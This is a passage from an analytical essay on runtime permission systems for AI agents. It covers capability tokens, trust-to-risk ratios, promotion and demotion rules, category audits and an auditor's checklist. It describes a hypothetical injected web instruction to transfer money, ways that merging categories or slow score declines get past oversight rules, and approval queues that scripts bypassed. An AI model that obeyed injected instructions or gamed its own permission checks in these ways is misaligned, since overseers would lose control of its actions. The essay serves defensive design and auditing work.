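Shi and colleagues argue that checking each action separately can't reliably prevent harmful sequences, because a step that looks harmless may prepare for a damaging one. They also prove that no program can determine in advance, for every possible agent, whether it will try to break a given set of permissions. In their proof, an agent runs an arbitrary program and deletes the system's files if that program ever finishes. Predicting whether the agent will delete the files would require solving the halting problem, which Alan Turing showed is impossible in general.

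A gateway can limit the agent despite the proof, because it doesn't have to predict what the agent will do. If the imaginary agent has no token for deleting files, it can't delete them whether or not the program finishes. The proof is a reason to enforce limits when the agent acts instead of relying on an inspection beforehand. These limits don't help with combinations of actions that the agent is allowed to take.

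Tokens in *AGENTCAP* can also list combinations of actions to deny. A designer could use this to stop an agent from posting to a shared channel in any session where it had read sales figures. But someone has to think of each combination, and an agent with 20 permitted actions has 190 possible pairs and 1,140 possible groups of three.

Separating the agents avoids the need for a list. Miller and colleagues show that in a true capability system, a program can pass a capability only to a program it can already reach, so two unconnected groups of programs stay separate. The studio could let one agent read sales figures and another post updates, connected only by a person who decides what to pass on. This takes some of the person's time, so it makes most sense for confidential data.

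### Letting stakes set the limit

Tokens limit the harm from a wrong category, but a designer still has to decide whether a good record is enough reason to issue a token. Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil (2026) argue in *Separating Capability from Permission* that authority should depend mainly on the possible harm, how easily someone can undo it, and who will answer for it. They use "capability" to mean an agent's skill.

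Their framework gives each agent two ratings from 1 to 5. The first describes what the agent can do and sets an upper limit on its permission. The second describes what it is allowed to do, from carrying out single tasks on command to operating under general policies without routine supervision. Reviewers choose a permission level that is within the limit and has acceptable risk. If even the lowest level is too risky, the developers have to redesign the system. Zheng and colleagues object that *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* provides no such procedure for choosing a level.

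Zheng and colleagues describe two agents that the company uses below their level of ability. The first finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could plan and carry out whole repairs alone, but a bad repair could corrupt other systems that use the data, so a person supervises it and approves important actions. The second helps engineers who review about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It could carry out some tasks, but it may only advise, because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once it is down a well. These cases show that reviewers can apply the framework, but they leave testing it more widely to future work.

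Shi and colleagues offer a numerical version. They measure the risk of an action by taking the highest of three scores:

risk = max(confidentiality of the data, irreversibility, extent of the effects)

The risk is the highest of the three scores, so scores of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1 give a risk of 0.9. Averaging them would give 0.37 and hide the fact that nobody could undo the action. By design, the measure excludes how likely a failure is. The system then divides trust by risk. It lets the agent act if the ratio is high, sends the action to a person if the ratio is middling, and blocks the action if the ratio is low.

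Trust here means confidence in the agent's current information, plan and tools, regardless of its track record. In a hypothetical example, an agent reads a web advertisement that contains a hidden instruction to transfer money. Shi and colleagues score the agent's information at 0.09, because it came from an unverified web page, and its plan at 0.3, because a transfer has nothing to do with what the user was doing. Multiplying these scores gives a trust of 0.027. The risk is 1, so the ratio of trust to risk is also 0.027, far below the level needed to act.

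Trust can't exceed 1, so if the agent needs a trust-to-risk ratio of 1.2 to act alone, as in another of Shi and colleagues' cases, no action with a risk above 0.83 can ever qualify. They don't state this limit, but it means a laundered record couldn't get a very risky action past their test. It could get one past Schachter's second gate, where a long enough record outweighs even the highest stakes.

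Ignoring likelihood causes the opposite problem when the risk is low. An action with a risk of 0.1 needs trust of only 0.12. If a designer used the track record as the measure of trust, an agent that misrouted seven tickets out of eight would still qualify to route them alone. Each mistake would do little harm, but together they would make the support desk useless.

The main argument for using an agent's track record is that a task's stakes are the same for a good agent and a bad one, so an operator can't use them to decide which to trust. Tomašev and colleagues use both stakes and track record. An agent's reputation can earn it standing permissions for routine, reversible work. For serious work, it gets access only for the current task, with human approval where appropriate. If its reputation suddenly drops, the system cancels its tokens and any it has passed on.

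Shajari makes the relationship more explicit by having the person or organisation responsible for the agent set a limit on its authority, while evidence raises or lowers that authority within the limit. The evidence must also fit current conditions. A trading agent that performed well in calm markets might have to return to making recommendations during a crash, even if the agent itself had not changed. Shajari tested the design only in invented trading scenarios with a simulated broker. The tests showed that the software rejected outdated orders, but not that the approach prevents harm in practice.

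Zheng and colleagues also give some weight to evidence. They would let an organisation give the data-repair agent more freedom as confidence grew and mistakes became easier to reverse. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether a track record can ever justify letting an agent take a very high-stakes action.

The amount of evidence required suggests that it usually can't. Suppose an operator will accept an average loss of $1 per action, and a token limits the most that one action can lose. Then

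highest acceptable failure rate = acceptable average loss ÷ largest possible loss

The table gives the number of clean runs needed to show a failure rate below that level with 95% confidence.

| Largest possible loss | Failure rate must be below | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 5% | 59 |
| $100 | 1% | 299 |
| $1,000 | 0.1% | 2,995 |
| $10,000 | 0.01% | 29,956 |

An agent that performed the last kind of action ten times a year would need almost 3,000 years to qualify for promotion. With a token that limits each loss to $20, it would need only 59 runs, so a designer can promote an agent sooner by lowering the limit. The calculation assumes that every failure costs the maximum, so it overstates the evidence needed if most mistakes are small.

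Many kinds of harm can't be capped the way a token caps the size of a refund. One example is the damage from a message that offends the studio's most important publisher. Without a credible figure for the largest possible loss, the designer can't calculate how long a track record the agent would need to send such messages itself, so it is safer to keep them in Draft however good the record is.

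## Changing the categories and auditing the result

Someone will soon ask a studio's agents to do work that its initial list of categories doesn't cover. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) argues that a vendor can't write the full list in advance, because customers choose an agent's tools and the model chooses what to do with them. It recommends that the system refuse each unlisted action an agent attempts and show the refusal to the operator, who then defines the action so that rules can apply to it.

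Changing a category's definition makes old logs harder to interpret. A reader can't tell from an entry marked "customer reply" whether that category included refund offers at the time. *Five Primitives* proposes issuing a new version of the definition for every change, instead of editing the old one, and having each log entry point to the version then in force.

A review of the written rules can miss a change in the categories. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026), which concerns data-sharing policies written by agents, tested this with a constructed set of edits. Six of the edits changed only a classification, and all six changed what the policy authorised without changing its text, so a reviewer comparing the old and new text would have seen no difference. The test doesn't show how often such edits happen in practice.

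### Who may change what in three designs

Weber and Taneja give the most explicit rule for promotion. An agent starts by only observing. It then drafts in a sandbox, drafts for real use with a person's approval, and finally acts alone under monitoring. The system divides its outputs for each skill into windows of equal size and calculates

correction rate = outputs in the window that a person corrected ÷ all outputs in the window

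Leaving the observation stage takes only a person's authorisation. Each later promotion has these conditions:

- The correction rate is lower than it was three windows earlier.
- The correction rate is at or below a fixed limit.
- If the system has a validated quality score, a set share of the outputs in the window reach the minimum score.
- A person has authorised the promotion, and the system has recorded this.

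Demotion happens automatically when the correction rate passes another limit, or when requests look too different from those the agent has handled before. The agent then has to meet all the conditions again, including a new authorisation.

Read literally, the rule can never promote an agent that needs no corrections, because a correction rate of zero cannot fall. Merging an easier task into the same skill between windows can also help an agent qualify. Suppose each window holds 50 outputs and the limit is 3%. In the first window, all 50 are publisher emails, and a person corrects five of them. The operator then adds status updates, which never need correcting, to the same skill. The next window holds 40 status updates and 10 publisher emails, with about one correction, so the rate falls from 10% to about 2%. The rate is now lower than before and under the limit, although the agent's emails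 have not improved.

The person who authorises the promotion could still refuse, but would see a correction rate that had just fallen by four-fifths. Weber and Taneja don't discuss who defines a skill or what happens to the agent's permission when someone merges or divides skills.

Larsen and Moghaddam focus on protecting the permission itself. They store it in the header of a text file that describes the skill. The permission lets an agent draft without executing, act after a person approves each draft, act while a person checks a sample, or act freely and be audited later. Agents can't write to the permission field. A fixed program may lower the permission after a severe regression, but only a person may raise it. Each change is a signed entry in the file's history, so an auditor can see who made it and when.

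Agents can still revise the rest of the file, because the design relies on them to improve the instructions as outcomes come in. In Larsen and Moghaddam's example, a sales agent may qualify leads freely but may only draft contract negotiations. If a revised file told it to offer promising leads a discount, the agent would be negotiating under its permission to qualify leads, even though the protected field hadn't changed.

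Larsen and Moghaddam acknowledge that their check covers the skill and not the content of the action. They also leave open how ordinary outcomes should raise or lower a permission, and don't say what happens when someone changes which actions a skill covers. One fix would be to tie the permission to a specific version of the skill's file. After any edit, the skill would return to drafting until a person confirmed that it still covered the same actions.

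### A rule that lowers authority quickly

Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, measured how a promotion and demotion rule behaves over time. Their rule moves an agent between six levels of authority, numbered 0 to 5, according to a score:

score = 0.5 × trust + 0.3 × stability − 0.2 × risk

The agent rises one level after three consecutive readings at least 0.05 above the top of its current level's range. If the score drops by more than 0.10 in one step, the agent falls immediately to the level the new score supports.

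The simulation compared two rules on the same 100 histories of 100 steps each. Conditions got worse at step 40 and began to recover at step 60. The slower rule waited for three readings before lowering or raising the agent's authority. When conditions worsened all at once, the quick rule lowered authority in the same step, and the slower rule did so two steps later. The quick rule also began restoring authority sooner, after 10.7 steps of recovery instead of 17.1.

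Shihab and colleagues then repeated the test with the same decline spread over several steps. The table shows the average number of bad steps, out of 20, at which the agent had more authority than its score supported.

| Time over which conditions worsened | Quick rule | Rule that waits in both directions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.8 | 9.8 |
| 5 steps | 18.9 | 10.1 |
| 10 steps | 18.2 | 10.3 |
| 20 steps | 15.9 | 9.9 |

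The quick rule does badly when the score declines gradually, because it reacts only to a single drop of more than 0.10. An agent whose score falls in smaller steps keeps its authority however low the score goes. Shihab and colleagues suggest also checking the current score, but haven't tested this. All their data are synthetic, no actual agent took part, and the levels don't correspond to particular permissions.

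The study uses one overall score and no action categories, but its rule shows how redrawing categories could weaken a demotion rule. Merging categories could hide a sudden failure. In the abrupt case, the score fell by about 0.31. If the affected actions made up only a quarter of a merged category, and the score were an average over the whole category, it would fall by about 0.08, which is too little to trigger the quick rule.

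Replacing a category with a new one could also undo a demotion. Suppose an agent has fallen to level 0 and its score then recovers to 0.536. It can climb to level 2 in six readings but no further, because rising to level 3 requires a score of 0.55. The rule places a new agent at the level its first score supports, however, and 0.536 supports level 3. If new categories started the same way, the operator could get the agent to level 3 immediately by replacing the old category.

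All three designs make it easier to lower an agent's authority than to raise it. Changes to the categories could follow the same principle. Any person or automatic check could add an approval requirement, but only a person with nothing to gain could remove one.

### No promotion by reclassification

None of these designs includes a test for redrawn categories. The test proposed here is that reclassification alone should never raise a permission. It is an inference from the cases of merging and splitting above, and nobody appears to have tried it on a working system.

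To apply it, an auditor lists the actions the agent may take without approval under the old categories and under the new ones. Every action on the new list must already be on the old one. The auditor then does the same for each lower level of permission. Past actions from the log are a good starting point, but the auditor also has to invent examples of actions the agent has never taken.

The closest published rule comes from Shajari. A change that allows even one request the agent couldn't make before must meet the requirements for a promotion, even if it narrows the agent's authority in other respects. A change that only narrows authority is exempt. Similarly, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, let authority shrink freely but require evidence before it grows. They also fix a ceiling when the user first grants authority, and no later evidence can raise it.

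Neither rule covers merged or divided track records, so an operator could get a promotion approved by presenting a merged record as the required evidence. The test proposed here therefore also requires new outcomes for the specific actions that would need less approval.

When categories are merged, the lowest permission among them therefore applies to the whole new category. If the studio merges support triage (Auto-Execute) with publisher emails (Draft), the merged category goes to Draft. But the combined record still qualifies for Auto-Execute, so the category would return to that level if the system recalculated the permission after the next approved ticket.

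Actions with the lower permission therefore have to keep it until the agent has earned the higher one on those actions. Under Schachter's thresholds, that takes twelve clean publisher emails, and tickets don't count. The system has to record which old category each action came from, so at first the merger changes little except the displayed category name.

After a category is split, each new category keeps its own successes and all of the parent's failures. In the earlier example, all three failed publisher emails were first contacts. A separate category for returning publishers would still start at Beta(8, 4) instead of Beta(8, 1), so it would stay in Draft. The parent's failures stop counting once the outcomes logged after the split are enough to justify the permission alone.

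If a new category keeps all of its parent's failures, its trust score can't be higher than the parent's, because it has at most as many successes and exactly as many failures. But the split can still raise the agent's permission by accident. Suppose a project-scoping record of Beta(3, 4) is in Restricted, and the studio splits off a kind of project that the agent has never scoped. The new category keeps the failures but has no successes, so it starts at Beta(1, 4). Its uncertainty of 0.40 is too high for the system to place it in Restricted, so the agent may draft again. The system therefore has to compare the two categories' permissions as well as their records.

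### The cost to honest agents

The rule for splits can penalize a reliable agent. Suppose the studio divides support triage among four regional teams. The agent has routed 84 tickets correctly and 7 incorrectly, and the successes are spread evenly. Each region would start with 21 successes and all 7 failures, or Beta(22, 8). Trust would be 0.73, so all four regions would go to Draft, although the agent is doing the same work as before.

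Each region would then need twelve clean drafts, or 48 in total, which would take about five days at ten tickets a day. A stricter bar, such as 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 2%, would require 149 clean drafts per region, or about two months for all four. Under that bar, an agent that writes three publisher emails a week would need almost a year for a single category.

Most of this burden is avoidable. Triage already had Auto-Execute, so no region gains a new permission by keeping it. Carrying failures over is meant to stop a part from gaining a permission its parent lacked. If the parent had the permission, each part can keep it unless its own share of the log contains noticeably more failures.

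An exception to the rule on mergers is justified when two teams have set up separate categories for the same work. Someone still has to check that the work is the same. One way is to remove the names from 20 past actions, ten from each category, and ask a reviewer who doesn't know the cases to sort them into the two categories. A reviewer who guessed would get 15 or more right about 2% of the time, so a score that high suggests a real difference. A low score is weaker evidence that the work is the same, and the reviewer could also overlook a difference in stakes.

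A deadline or a backlog of drafts doesn't justify an exception, since neither is evidence about the agent. Whoever grants an exception should record the reason, the exact version of the categories and the evidence available at the time. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) sets a similar condition for moving an AI system from one environment to another, such as from testing to live use. The approval must cover what the organisation deploys, come from someone entitled to give it, and come after the evidence for it. None of the frameworks the paper surveys checks that order. Without such a check, an operator can approve a merger of categories in March and look for outcomes to support it in April.

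### An audit of 1,000 emails

Suppose an agent has drafted 1,000 emails under careful review. Of these, 900 went to colleagues, 90 were ordinary messages to customers, and 10 promised a customer a refund. The agent may send emails without approval if the operator can show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 2%.

When a record contains failures, the simple formula for clean runs no longer works. The upper bound is then the failure rate p at which the chance of seeing f failures or fewer in n attempts is exactly 5%:

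Σ C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i) = 0.05

The sum runs from i = 0 to i = f, and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i attempts out of n. In most spreadsheets, BETA.INV(0.95, f + 1, n − f) gives the answer directly.

| Kind of email | Emails | Failures | Observed failure rate | Upper bound | Below 2%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | 900 | 2 | 0.2% | 0.7% | Yes |
| To customers | 90 | 3 | 3.3% | 8.4% | No |
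| Refund promises | 10 | 2 | 20% | 51% | No |
| All together | 1,000 | 7 | 0.7% | 1.3% | Yes |

If all the emails share a category, the agent is allowed to promise refunds by itself, although two of its ten promises were wrong and the true failure rate for refund promises could be as high as one in two. Even if seven of the ten had been wrong, the pool would contain 12 failures and the upper bound on its failure rate would be 1.9%, which is still low enough to pass.

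There are five ways to group three kinds of email. The table gives the upper bound that would apply to each kind under each grouping, with passing bounds in bold.

| Grouping | Internal | To customers | Refund promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| All together | **1.3%** | **1.3%** | **1.3%** |
| Internal with customer emails, refunds separate | **1.1%** | **1.1%** | 51% |
| Internal with refunds, customer emails separate | **1.0%** | 8.4% | **1.0%** |
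| Customer emails with refunds, internal separate | **0.7%** | 10.2% | 10.2% |
| All separate | **0.7%** | 8.4% | 51% |

Internal mail passes however these emails are grouped. Customer emails and refund promises pass only when they share a category with internal mail, so the auditor should report that those two decisions depend on the grouping.

So many failures in external mail would be unlikely by chance alone. If all emails were equally likely to fail, the probability that at least five of the seven failures would be among the 100 external ones is about 1 in 6,000. The auditor also had reason to compare external mail with the rest before seeing the results.

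Internal mail also includes different kinds of email, so the auditor should try dividing it too. Suppose both of its failures were among 40 emails with attachments. The upper bound on the failure rate for those 40 would be 15%, and the operator should return internal emails with attachments to Draft. Two failures are weak evidence, but they are enough to justify a change that only adds review.

Keeping the external mail under review takes fairly little work, because it makes up only a tenth of the emails. It also accounts for five of the seven failures. If the next 1,000 emails are similar, a person who reads the 100 external ones might catch five failures.

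The agent could eventually earn permission for customer emails, but with three failures on record, it needs to write 296 more without a mistake. At the current mix, that means writing about 3,300 more emails of all kinds. Refund promises need 303 more, which means about 30,000 emails. Jarmak points out that some actions are too rare for an agent to earn more autonomy from its record on them, even a clean one, and recommends permanent human approval for actions that are irreversible or could do widespread harm. Larsen and Moghaddam likewise require approval for refunds above a threshold, whatever the agent's record on other actions.

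The no-promotion test would catch this problem only if someone had changed the categories. If the three kinds of email had been separate and in Draft, merging them would have raised two permissions without any new outcomes. But if the studio had used a single "email" category from the start, there would be no change to test, and only recalculating the bounds under other groupings would reveal the problem.

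### A checklist for an auditor

1. Get every past version of the category list, and check that each log entry points to the version in force at the time.
2. Check that the log includes proposals that reviewers rejected, that timed out or that the agent abandoned. A log of completed actions alone makes the agent look better than it is.
3. Find out who or what recorded each outcome. Zhang and Zhang warn that an agent which produces its own evidence has partial control over its own authority.
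4. List every merger, split, new name and moved action since the last audit, with the person who approved it and what that person stood to gain.
5. Sort the log, and some invented actions, under the old and new categories. Mark each action that now needs less approval.
6. For each marked action, count the outcomes logged after the change. If they don't earn the permission by themselves and nobody recorded a justified exception, restore the old permission.
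7. Recalculate the upper bound for each category, then again after dividing it by recipient, amount, tool and whether someone can undo the action. Report every permission that depends on the grouping.
8. Check the dates. The category and the bar should come before the outcomes, and the outcomes before the approval.
9. In a test environment, reject an action and try to make it run anyway, including with parts of the approval system switched off. Jarmak's own approval queue failed this kind of check, because some scripts skipped the approval when a component was missing.
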